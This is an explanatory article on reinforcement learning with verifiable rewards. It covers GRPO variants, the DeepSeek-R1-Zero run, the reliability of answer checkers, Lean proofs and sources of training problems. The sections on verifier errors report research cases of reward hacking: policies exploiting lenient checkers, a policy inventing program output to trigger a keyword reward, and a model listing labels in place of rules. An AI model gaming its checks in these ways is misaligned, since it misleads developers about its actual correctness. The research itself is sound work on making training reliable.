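ByteDance started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, and tested on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students. Ordinary GRPO reached 30%. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model, and the ByteDance researchers suspected that its paper left out important details. Their own method, DAPO, got to 50% in half as many training steps. They added the changes one at a time:

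| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore rollouts that hit the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalize excessive length gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Discard groups without a signal | 50% |

The last change, which addresses the zero advantages in the eight-rollout example, produced the biggest gain. The program discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling new questions until the batch is full. This takes extra rollouts, but the researchers found that training reached the same accuracy sooner. Each change was added on top of the earlier ones, so a different order might have changed the gain from each.

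Two of the other changes concern rollouts that hit the length limit, which ordinarily count as wrong even if their reasoning was sound up to that point. ByteDance first excluded these rollouts from the update, and later added a penalty that grows linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480, so a rollout of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5.

The equal-weight change fixes a flaw in how GRPO averages. GRPO averages over the tokens in each rollout and then over the rollouts, so a token in a long rollout counts for less. If two wrong rollouts both have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000, GRPO discourages each token of the longer one only a tenth as strongly. Liu and colleagues independently identified the same flaw and argue that it trains the policy to write longer answers when it is wrong and shorter ones when it is right. They found the same division by length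 in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it.

Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the rollout's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. In the example with two correct rollouts out of eight, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25. A question with one correct rollout then gets 44% of the total push that a question with four correct gets, compared with 66% under GRPO. A question's weight is now proportional to p(1 − p), which Röpke and colleagues also use to decide which problems are worth training on.

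In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter while keeping accuracy about the same, so its main demonstrated benefit is saving tokens. It is less clear whether the extra weight on hard questions does any harm, since DAPO kept the division by the standard deviation and still did well.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, introduces GSPO, a method intended to make training more stable. The team reports that GRPO can make large models collapse during training, and that returning to an earlier checkpoint often doesn't help. It attributes the problem to the ratio w, which is meant to correct for the difference between the old policy and the new one. This correction is reliable only when averaged over many samples, but GRPO applies it to a single sampled token at each position, which adds noise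 that builds up over long rollouts.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. In a 30-billion-parameter model of this kind, about 10% of the active experts changed after each update, even for the same rollout. A token's probability could therefore jump for reasons that had little to do with the reward. The Qwen team had previously recorded which experts the old policy used and forced the new policy to use the same ones, which required extra memory and communication.

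GSPO replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole rollout,

s = ( π(o | q) / π_old(o | q) )^(1/|o|),

where |o| is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Since averaging over thousands of tokens keeps s very close to 1, the Qwen team set the clipping limits at 0.9997 and 1.0004. If one token in a good 5,000-token rollout doubles in probability and the rest stay the same, s is 1.00014, and GSPO keeps the whole rollout. GRPO would have dropped that token. If every token becomes 0.05% more probable, s is 1.0005, and GSPO drops the entire rollout, while GRPO would have kept all of it.

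In the team's experiments, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still learned faster, and it no longer needed the recorded experts. Alibaba used it to train its Qwen3 models. However, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) questions the explanation. It reports experiments on the same 30-billion-parameter model design with and without the sequence ratio as a weight, keeping the sequence-level clipping in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that most of GSPO's benefit comes from the clipping. *HISPO* (2026) notes a drawback of GSPO, which treats a whole chain of reasoning as one unit and so can't distinguish between its parts.

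CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced in 2025, keeps a ratio for each token. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) explains that PPO's clipping sets a token's gradient to zero once the clipped term takes effect. CISPO limits only the token's weight, so the token still contributes to the update. This matters most for rare tokens, which reach the upper limit soonest.

### Which update rules developers use

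Most published accounts of this kind of training describe GRPO or a method derived from it. Li and colleagues find GRPO-style training in reports on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K1.5, Qwen3, Mistral's Magistral, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron, all of which came out in 2025.

Research papers from 2026 mostly build on the repaired versions. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses DAPO as its baseline, with groups of 16 and the same clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.28. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO for all its agent training, and *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) uses GSPO to train models to write and answer peer reviews. *Regularized Score Centering*, from November, uses CISPO as one of its baselines. These papers don't show what the largest closed models use.

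The choice of rule may also get more attention than it deserves. Li and colleagues warn that two developers can use the same rule with very different problems, verifiers and base models, so the rule alone can't explain a gain.

### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known demonstration of the loop on its own. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and skipped supervised fine-tuning, so the model saw no worked solutions at this stage. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers.

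The reward had two parts with equal weight, one for a correct answer in mathematics, programming or logic and one for using the required format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models here because it had seen policies learn to exploit them. The run took 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts, and used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for 198 hours. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, not counting pretraining.

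On AIME 2024, the model's average score with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. These figures come from the latest version of DeepSeek's paper. The first version reported 71.0% for single attempts, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) and many other accounts repeat.

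The base model's training text runs to July 2024, after that year's AIME, so the model could have memorized the answers. DeepSeek removed text that overlapped with test questions but acknowledges that its filter can't catch paraphrases. But the model scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the cutoff, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

R1-Zero's responses became much longer during training, although DeepSeek didn't directly reward length. Liu and colleagues compared the base model with R1-Zero on 500 competition problems. Correct responses grew from an average of 621 characters to 4,965, and wrong ones from 1,039 to 8,206. They suspect that GRPO's length bias caused part of this growth, but it probably isn't the main cause, because it should make correct answers shorter, and those grew about eightfold, as wrong ones did. Longer reasoning seems to have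 helped the model get answers right. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both accuracy and response length jumped.

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of reasoning, probably because most of its pretraining text was in those two languages and nothing in the reward discouraged mixing. It was also weak on tasks unlike those it had trained on. It scored 46.6% on a test of following formatting instructions, while the finished DeepSeek-R1, whose training included further stages using example answers and human preferences, scored 83.3%.

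### Whether the self-reflection was new

DeepSeek highlighted that R1-Zero increasingly stopped to check its work and try another approach during training. In one rollout, it interrupted its work on an algebra problem to write, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the model had developed reasoning strategies without being taught them.

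The count is weaker evidence than it looks because responses eight times as long would contain more of these words even if the model reflected no more often per page, and DeepSeek doesn't mention adjusting for length. The late surge in "wait" also began around when DeepSeek doubled the length limit.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the behavior was there before reinforcement learning. They ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on the 500 problems with the same template and searched its responses for signs of self-reflection, using a list of keywords and a second language model as a judge. The base model already produced a fair number, including phrases like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." This is unsurprising given DeepSeek's account of the pretraining data, which included a lot of mathematics and code. Some web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says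 it didn't include on purpose.

Both sides agree that R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model. Most likely, the base model had learned this behavior from text and the policy gradient made it much more common.

It is less certain that reflection improves the answers. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, then compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Reflection could still help. A model may be more likely to recheck its work when an attempt is going badly, in which case equal accuracy could hide a benefit. Reflection may also have helped the policy find correct answers during training, which the comparison doesn't measure.

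Liu and colleagues also showed that a before-and-after comparison can easily exaggerate the effect of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a small base model that many researchers used to reproduce R1-Zero. Before reinforcement learning, it averaged 0% on five mathematics benchmarks with DeepSeek's template, 26.5% with Alibaba's template and 38.2% with no template. After reinforcement learning with Alibaba's template, it averaged 51.4%, a gain of 51, 25 or 13 points depending on which starting score is used.

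## Which tasks a program can check, and how often the check is wrong

GRPO computes its advantages from the verifier's scores, so if the verifier accepts a wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

A task suits RLVR if it has a definite outcome, the check is quick, the right answer is hard to guess, and the policy succeeds at least occasionally. The fog problem meets all four conditions for most models. A request for a moving poem about fog has no definite outcome. A proposed battery material has one, but someone would have to run a laboratory experiment for every rollout. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took about 5.3 million rollouts, so even a one-minute check would add up to ten years of processor time. A true-or-false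 question is quick to check, but random guessing is right half the time. On a famous open problem, the policy may never succeed.

### Matching a final answer

For a mathematics problem, the verifier extracts the policy's final answer, converts both it and the reference answer to a standard form, and compares the two. The simplest verifiers compare the text. Others allow a small numerical difference, or use an algebra program to recognize that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1.

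These comparisons can reject a correct answer because of how it is written. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as writing a fraction as a decimal or adding a period at the end. Four common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of them were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the cases. With the library's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Real models don't produce all these variations equally often, so the figures are better evidence of where checkers fail than of how often they fail in training.

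One of the four checkers also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative difference of 0.01%, so it rejected answers that were off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted them when it was 10,000 or more. For the fog problem, where the correct answer is 2,048, it would reject 2,049. If the city were ten times as wide, the correct answer would be 20,480, and it would accept 20,481.

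### Running a program against tests

For a programming task, the verifier runs the policy's program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It misses a mistake when no test covers it. Suppose the task is to compute how long the fog takes to cross a city of any width, and a program counts only complete 9-mile stretches. For 72 miles, it correctly returns 2,048 minutes. For 75 miles, it also returns 2,048, although the answer is about 2,133. If every test uses a width that is a multiple of 9 miles, the program gets full reward.

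*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measured how often tests pass wrong programs on MBPP, a standard set of short Python exercises. About 15% of a base model's programs passed the original tests but failed a larger set. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger set also rejected some correct programs. The weak tests inflated the reward during training but barely affected accuracy on held-out problems, and the share of reward going to wrong programs didn't grow.

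Larger software tasks leave more room for error. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug fixes. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Adding tests written by a language model didn't reliably solve the problem, because 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct patch.

### Checking a formal proof

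Lean, a proof assistant, checks every step of the reasoning, which answer matchers and test suites don't check at all. Theorems and proofs in Lean are computer code. For example, the policy might get the statement "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true" as code. It then writes a series of tactics, commands that each change what remains to be proved. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that users have to trust, checks the finished proof. Any valid proof passes, so no reference proof is needed.

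*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained using Lean to check its proofs. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics, and a search program tries them. The network first learned from about 300,000 proof steps in human-written proofs. It then tried to prove or disprove about 80 million statements, which a language model had translated into Lean from about a million problems written in ordinary language. Each tactic received a reward of −1, which encouraged short proofs. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained for days on variations of the problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal.

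Later systems have made formal proofs much cheaper to produce. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) and Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) report provers that also learned from Lean through large-scale reinforcement learning. The Leanstral model, which is open, submits a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. Logical Intelligence reports that its *Aleph prover* achieved a perfect score on PutnamBench, a set of problems from the main American mathematics contest for undergraduates.

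| System | PutnamBench problems solved | Effort per problem |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof (November 2025) | 56.1% of a held-out subset | 500 days on one Google TPU chip |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, light setting (December 2025) | 359 of 660 | 8 × 8 attempts |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, high setting | 580 | $300 or more, by Mistral AI's estimate |
| Leanstral 1.5 (July 2026) | 587 of 672 | About $4 |
| Aleph Prover (August 2026) | 672 of 672 | About $74 |

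General-purpose models can now do this work without special training as provers. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, combined Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with Lean, an evolutionary search and AlphaProof. The system solved 9 of 353 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about number sequences. A much simpler version, in which Gemini alternated between writing and checking, solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest. Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) also report state-of-the-art results from general-purpose models that break a proof into smaller parts and check them with Lean.

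Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the problem someone meant to pose. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings and, in 398 cases, produced a certificate that the statement was faulty, for example because it was false or its assumptions contradicted each other. Some faults come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a formula that looks right can mean something else. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a similar problem when their system proved two Erdős statements that used the wrong notion of density. They corrected the statements, and the system proved those too.

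Bad translations probably do less harm in training than in a benchmark. Hubert and colleagues point out that a mistranslated problem is still a valid formal problem, which the policy can try to prove or disprove. The reward is correct for the statement as written, although the policy won't learn much from a trivial statement.

Software bugs threaten the reward more directly. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, one tactic could report success without a complete proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 system, depended on this bug. Checking runs on ordinary processors and can also delay training, so *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) trains models to predict Lean's response and uses the real check less often.

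### Stated constraints and measured outcomes

Some instructions include requirements that a short program can test. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt whose answer must have three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". The program counts the bullets and searches for the two words. It can reward only answers that meet all three requirements, or give a reward of 2/3 for meeting two. Either way, three bullets that each contain only the word "Paris" would pass.

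Dash and colleagues used rule-based checks of this kind only for grading, and trained the policy on a language model's judgment of each requirement. The policy gained up to 11.1 points on IFEval, a standard test of following such instructions. But when the policy judged its own answers without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% even as the reward it gave itself rose. The rule-based check revealed the decline because the policy could not influence how that check graded answers.

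In games and some technical tasks, the reward can be a measurement, such as the result of a chess match. *The Past Is Not Past* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions rewards for locating an event in a video and for ranking search results. The ranking measure, nDCG@10, looks at the first ten results and gives more credit for relevant documents nearer the top. If only one document is relevant, the score is 1 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes third.

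A checker can accept answers that miss the purpose of the task. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which a model has to find the rule that explains how a set of examples is labeled. The checker tested only whether the answer produced the right labels. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model trained with RLVR listed the labels instead of giving a general rule.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

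Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, and the policy works out the answer in 10% of its rollouts and guesses in the rest. A quarter of the guesses are right, so 10% + 22.5% = 32.5% of the rollouts earn the reward. More than two-thirds of those are lucky guesses, and GRPO reinforces their reasoning as strongly as the sound reasoning. Asking for the answer without listing options makes a correct guess much less likely.

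The answer to an open question can also be easy to guess. Problem 5 of the 2024 olympiad asks for the smallest number of attempts in which a snail can be sure of crossing a board with hidden monsters. An answer matcher would give full reward for writing "3", which is correct, but the difficulty lies in proving it. Four of the problems AlphaProof attempted, including this one, asked for an answer as well as a proof. Hubert and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate hundreds of candidate answers, and the right one was among them for all four problems. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong candidates and proved the right answer to three of the problems, but it never found a proof for Problem 5.

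Gupta and Joshi note that whether this counts as a verifier error depends on what the reward is for. The matcher was wrong to give the reward if developers want valid reasoning, but not if they want only correct final answers.

### How often answer checkers are wrong

Researchers usually report a checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and its recall, the share of right answers that it accepts. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured both for three rule-based checkers on problems from four mathematics training sets. Precision was above 99%, but recall averaged 86% and fell to 78% on the most difficult set. Rules can reject a right answer written in a different form, such as "180 minutes" when the key has "3 hours". Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models, because they solve harder problems whose answers are more complicated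 to compare. On general science questions, recall fell below 60%.

A language model can recognize more of these equivalent answers. Huang and colleagues had a small model recheck only the answers that the rules had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% using rules alone. Training took 25.7% longer.

The evidence is mixed on whether developers should fine-tune a model specifically for checking. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared 13 model-based checkers on 168 mathematical answers. The general-purpose Qwen3-4B agreed with the correct verdict on 92.26% of them, while specially tuned checkers scored below 90%, mainly because they rejected too many right answers. In Huang and colleagues' tests, tuned checkers accepted a larger share of right answers than untuned ones, but the models being trained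 learned to exploit some of the tuned checkers.

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for several checkers, including two on the same benchmark, MATH-500:

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on other data | 2.0% | 39.2% |

When rule-based checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject right answers. Language models used as checkers often accept wrong ones, though they can also be too strict, as the last row shows. The reference answers contain mistakes as well. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers collected answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4% were correct.

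### What random errors do to the reward

Let a be the false-positive rate, the probability that a checker accepts a wrong answer, and b the false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a right one. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, right answers contribute p(1 − b) to the average reward and wrong answers contribute (1 − p)a. Adding the two gives

average reward = a + p(1 − a − b).

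If the policy's success rate is p, a perfect checker gives an average reward of p. A checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers (a = 0.05) and rejects 15% of correct ones (b = 0.15) gives an average of 0.05 + 0.8p. The constant 0.05 has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. When the success rate rises by 10 percentage points, the average reward rises by 0.08 instead of 0.10, so the signal is at 80% of full strength. A checker keeps a fraction 1 − a − b of the signal, which is 90% for the rule-based checker in the table and only 50% for the language model.

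*Rate or Fate?* (2026) identifies the factor 1 − a − b as Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. If the index is zero, right and wrong answers earn the same reward on average, so the policy has nothing to learn from. If it is negative, wrong answers earn more on average than right ones.

Even a low false-positive rate matters on hard problems, where there are many more wrong answers to accept. For a = 0.05 and b = 0.15:

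| Chance of solving the problem | Average reward | Share of rewarded answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 6% |
| 10% | 0.13 | 35% |
| 1% | 0.058 | 85% |

In the last row, right answers contribute 0.01 × 0.85 = 0.0085 to the average reward and wrong ones contribute 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. The policy can still learn, because a right answer is 17 times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one. But it learns slowly, because in a group of eight rollouts the chance of rewarding at least one right answer is under 7%, while the chance of rewarding at least one wrong answer is 33%. Precision measured on easier problems is therefore a poor guide to how reliable the rewards will be on hard ones.

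Experiments mostly show that policies can tolerate a lot of random noise. In one that Gupta and Joshi report, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which reduces the factor to 0.2. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Qwen models may be an unusually easy case, since a related one improved on this benchmark even with random rewards. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that level.

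False positives also harm training more than false negatives do. In programming experiments with the factor held at 0.3, models reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. This is one reason to prefer a strict checker to a lenient one.

### Errors that depend on how the answer is written

The calculation treats a and b as constants, which is reasonable only if the errors don't depend on how the policy writes its answers. If they do, the policy can change the error rates by changing its style, and the reward encourages this.

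This usually helps when the errors are false negatives. If a checker rejects answers that end in a period, only rollouts without the period earn a reward, so the policy learns to leave it out and b falls during training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When their checker rejected right answers in a common mathematical layout, the policy stopped using that layout and reached about the same accuracy as with a perfect checker, but later.

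False positives can be much worse, because the policy may learn to produce them. Egashira and colleagues also built checkers that accepted any response containing a particular word. Accuracy reached 85.6% with a perfect checker, leveled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". A policy can begin with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, but to include "python" it wrote imitation programs and invented their output. In another run, the checker accepted answers that were close to correct. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so nearly all rollouts got the same reward and the policy stopped improving.

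The checker's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly, since the policy collapsed even in cases where the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first. Whether the policy sometimes used the word by chance, and how much it gained when it did, mattered more. When the word earned a reward only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it. Similarly, the weak MBPP tests accepted many wrong programs, but the policy didn't learn to produce more of them.

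Reward can rise during training even when the verifier is accepting wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that developers generally can't detect these errors from what they observe during training alone. They need some independent information about correctness, such as an audit of a sample of the answers. In experiments that included a language model, Moya and colleagues used partial audits to correct the training updates, which led to fewer accepted errors and more correct answers.

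## Where the training problems come from and what they cost

Even with a perfect verifier, RLVR needs problems with reliable answers, and these are scarce, so it largely replaces a shortage of text with a shortage of problems. *Webscale-RL* (Cen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that existing reinforcement learning datasets contain under 10 billion tokens, compared with more than a trillion for pretraining. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because the model can write thousands of tokens for every question.

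Yu and colleagues, who surveyed ways of coping with this shortage, divide it into external and internal scarcity. External scarcity is a lack of answers, labels and expert examples. Internal scarcity is a limit on the number and length of rollouts a developer can run. More computing power relieves only internal scarcity, so developers still need a source of questions and answer keys.

### Exams and competitions

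Exam and competition problems usually come with an answer key. DeepScaleR, a public set of about 40,000 mathematics problems, draws on competitions and older datasets. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B model on 1,209 of these problems. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%.

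Much of that gain came from learning to format answers properly. Before training, only 60% of the model's responses to MATH500 put the final answer in the box that the grader checks. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any readable answer, right or wrong, the score still reached 65.0%. Separately, at least one of the 1,209 answer keys was wrong.

The supply of such problems is also hard to expand. Cen and colleagues rate DeepScaleR's potential for growth as low, because it depends on competitions and human annotation.

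### Code repositories

Public code repositories are a larger source, and the tests that programmers write can serve as the answer key. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that starts with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program). It looks for accepted changes that come with a clear description of the problem and add or modify tests. A language model works out how to install the program, and the pipeline then runs the tests with and without the change. At least one test must fail without the change, every failing test must pass with it, and no other test may break. Only 21,336 tasks, or 4.7% of the pull requests, meet all the conditions.

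Developers can also create tasks by breaking code that works. In SWE-smith, a language model or a simple rule introduces a bug, and the pipeline keeps the bug if it makes at least one existing test fail. This produces many more tasks from each repository, but artificial bugs may differ from the ones programmers make. Kourabi and Patel think leading laboratories probably combine both methods.

*No Second Run* (2026) reports a much higher yield. Its pipeline turned more than 84% of the collected pull requests into tasks, 220,000 in all. It generated tests for them, so it didn't need tests that programmers had already written. Generated tests can be less reliable, however, because they often reject correct patches, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified found. The yield also measures only how many tasks could run, not how much a policy would learn from them.

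The developers in *No Second Run* used the tasks to produce more text for pretraining. They had small and medium-sized open models attempt the tasks, and after filtering they kept 1.1 million attempts, totaling more than 100 billion tokens. That is only 0.3% of the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek-V4 trained on, but it shows that tasks can directly add to the supply of text. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* suggests that most environments may eventually be used mainly to generate fine-tuning examples.

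### Puzzles that a program generates

A program can generate a puzzle and its answer key together. In the number game Countdown, for example, the program picks a few numbers and a target, and the policy has to combine the numbers with arithmetic to reach the target. The verifier checks that the policy's expression uses the right numbers and equals the target. A developer can make the puzzles harder by setting the program to use more numbers or a larger target.

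In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) published more than 100 such generators, covering algebra, logic, graphs and games. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on generated mathematics problems and tested them on MATH, the benchmark from which MATH500 was drawn. The score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, but that of Meta's Llama 3.2 rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On a benchmark of school word problems, both gained half a point, which is within the statistical error.

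Training on one kind of puzzle sometimes greatly improved accuracy on another. Training the Qwen model on algorithmic puzzles raised its accuracy on generated algebra problems from 24% to 53%. But training it on algebra or games lowered its accuracy on a set of visual pattern puzzles from 6.5% to about 4.2%. A generator can produce as many puzzles as a developer wants, but all of one kind, so someone has to keep inventing new generators.

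### Questions written from web pages

Cen and colleagues tried to get more variety by converting ordinary web text into questions. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model discards pages that have little content or make no sense on their own.
2. It assigns each remaining page a subject and up to three kinds of reader, such as a patient or a health journalist.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes questions that such a reader might ask, each with a short answer taken from the page.
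4. A smaller model checks that the page supports the answer and that the question doesn't give it away.

The pipeline produced 1.2 million questions from about a million documents. GPT-4.1 can copy the answers from the documents instead of solving the problems, so errors in the documents can carry over into the answer key.

Cen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 150,000 of the questions. Its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 52.1%. The best alternative, further pretraining on a cleaned-up version of the source text, averaged 48.7%. The MATH500 score improved most, from 47.6% to 58.0%, while the programming scores barely changed.

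Cen and colleagues also report that RLVR needed about a hundredth as many tokens as further pretraining. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, RLVR with about 10 million tokens matched further pretraining with a billion. But they counted only the tokens in the source documents. They left out the rollouts and the work of GPT-4.1, and also the language model that graded each answer, which they call a bottleneck. The result is evidence that RLVR can get more out of scarce text, but doing so takes computing power that the comparison doesn't measure.

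*Golden Goose* (2026) pursues the same goal with a different pipeline, which turned web text that has no checkable answers into about 700,000 tasks.

### Problems that models write

A model can also write its own problems, but the right answers still have to be established. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. If the program runs safely and gives the same output every time, it becomes a task. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The answers are reliable, but the method works only for problems that can be written as programs.

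In *R-Zero* (2025), one copy of a model, the Challenger, writes problems, and another, the Solver, answers each one several times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the answer key, with no external program to verify it. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base had gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning.

The most common answer may be wrong. If the Solver gives the wrong answer 2,304 to the fog problem in 40% of its attempts and 2,048 in 30%, the answer key becomes 2,304, and training makes the mistake more common. Voting therefore works best on problems that the model already tends to get right.

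Röpke and colleagues start from problems with known answers and have the model change them. Two kinds of change are meant to keep the answer the same. For example, the model can move a problem about a fog bank from a city to a scientific experiment, or add an irrelevant sentence about fog creeping over rooftops, and the answer is still 2,048. A third kind changes the mathematics, so the model also has to work out a new answer. In one example, the fog starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes and slows "uniformly" to half that speed by the far side of the 72-mile city. The model's answer of 384 minutes is right if the fog slows steadily over time, but if it slows steadily over distance, the answer is about 399 minutes.

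Their system sorts problems by setting, such as scientific or economic. A new problem replaces an old one in the same category only if it has a higher value of p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate. This favors problems that the model solves about half the time. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| Training | School problems | Harder school problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 62.6% | 68.0% |
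| RLVR on the original templates | 85.4% | 51.6% | 62.6% |
| RLVR on evolving problems | 94.1% | 65.5% | 69.6% |

Ordinary RLVR on easy problems made this model worse, and evolving problems prevented that. The gain on MATH500 is well within the margin of error of about 4 points.

Röpke and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check the new problems and found that 22% were invalid when the untrained model changed only the setting, and 44% when it used all three kinds of change. Before training, choosing problems by success rate helped filter out the invalid ones, because a model seldom gives the "right" answer to a broken problem. After training, problems with a high p(1 − p) were instead more likely to be invalid. Röpke and colleagues suspect that the stronger model had trouble writing valid problems that were still hard for it, so a growing share of the remaining problems were invalid.

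### Choosing problems of the right difficulty

Whatever its source, a problem helps only if the policy solves it sometimes but not always, because a group of rollouts with identical scores contributes nothing to the update. For an Epoch AI newsletter in early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 64 rollouts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success, compared with 28% for a group of 16.

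A task that the policy never solves may be impossible. One founder would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer. But including some unsolved tasks can be useful, because the policy may learn the missing skills from easier ones. If practice on other tasks raises the pass rate from 0.1% to 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 rollouts rises from 6% to 73%, and the policy can start learning from the task itself. This works only if the tasks require some of the same skills, which is one reason an interviewee wanted tasks that build on each other.

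Among easier tasks, an interviewee suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. Such a task still provides a signal, since a group of eight rollouts at 70% contains both successes and failures 94% of the time. The cutoff makes more sense as a way to save rollouts for tasks the policy can learn more from.

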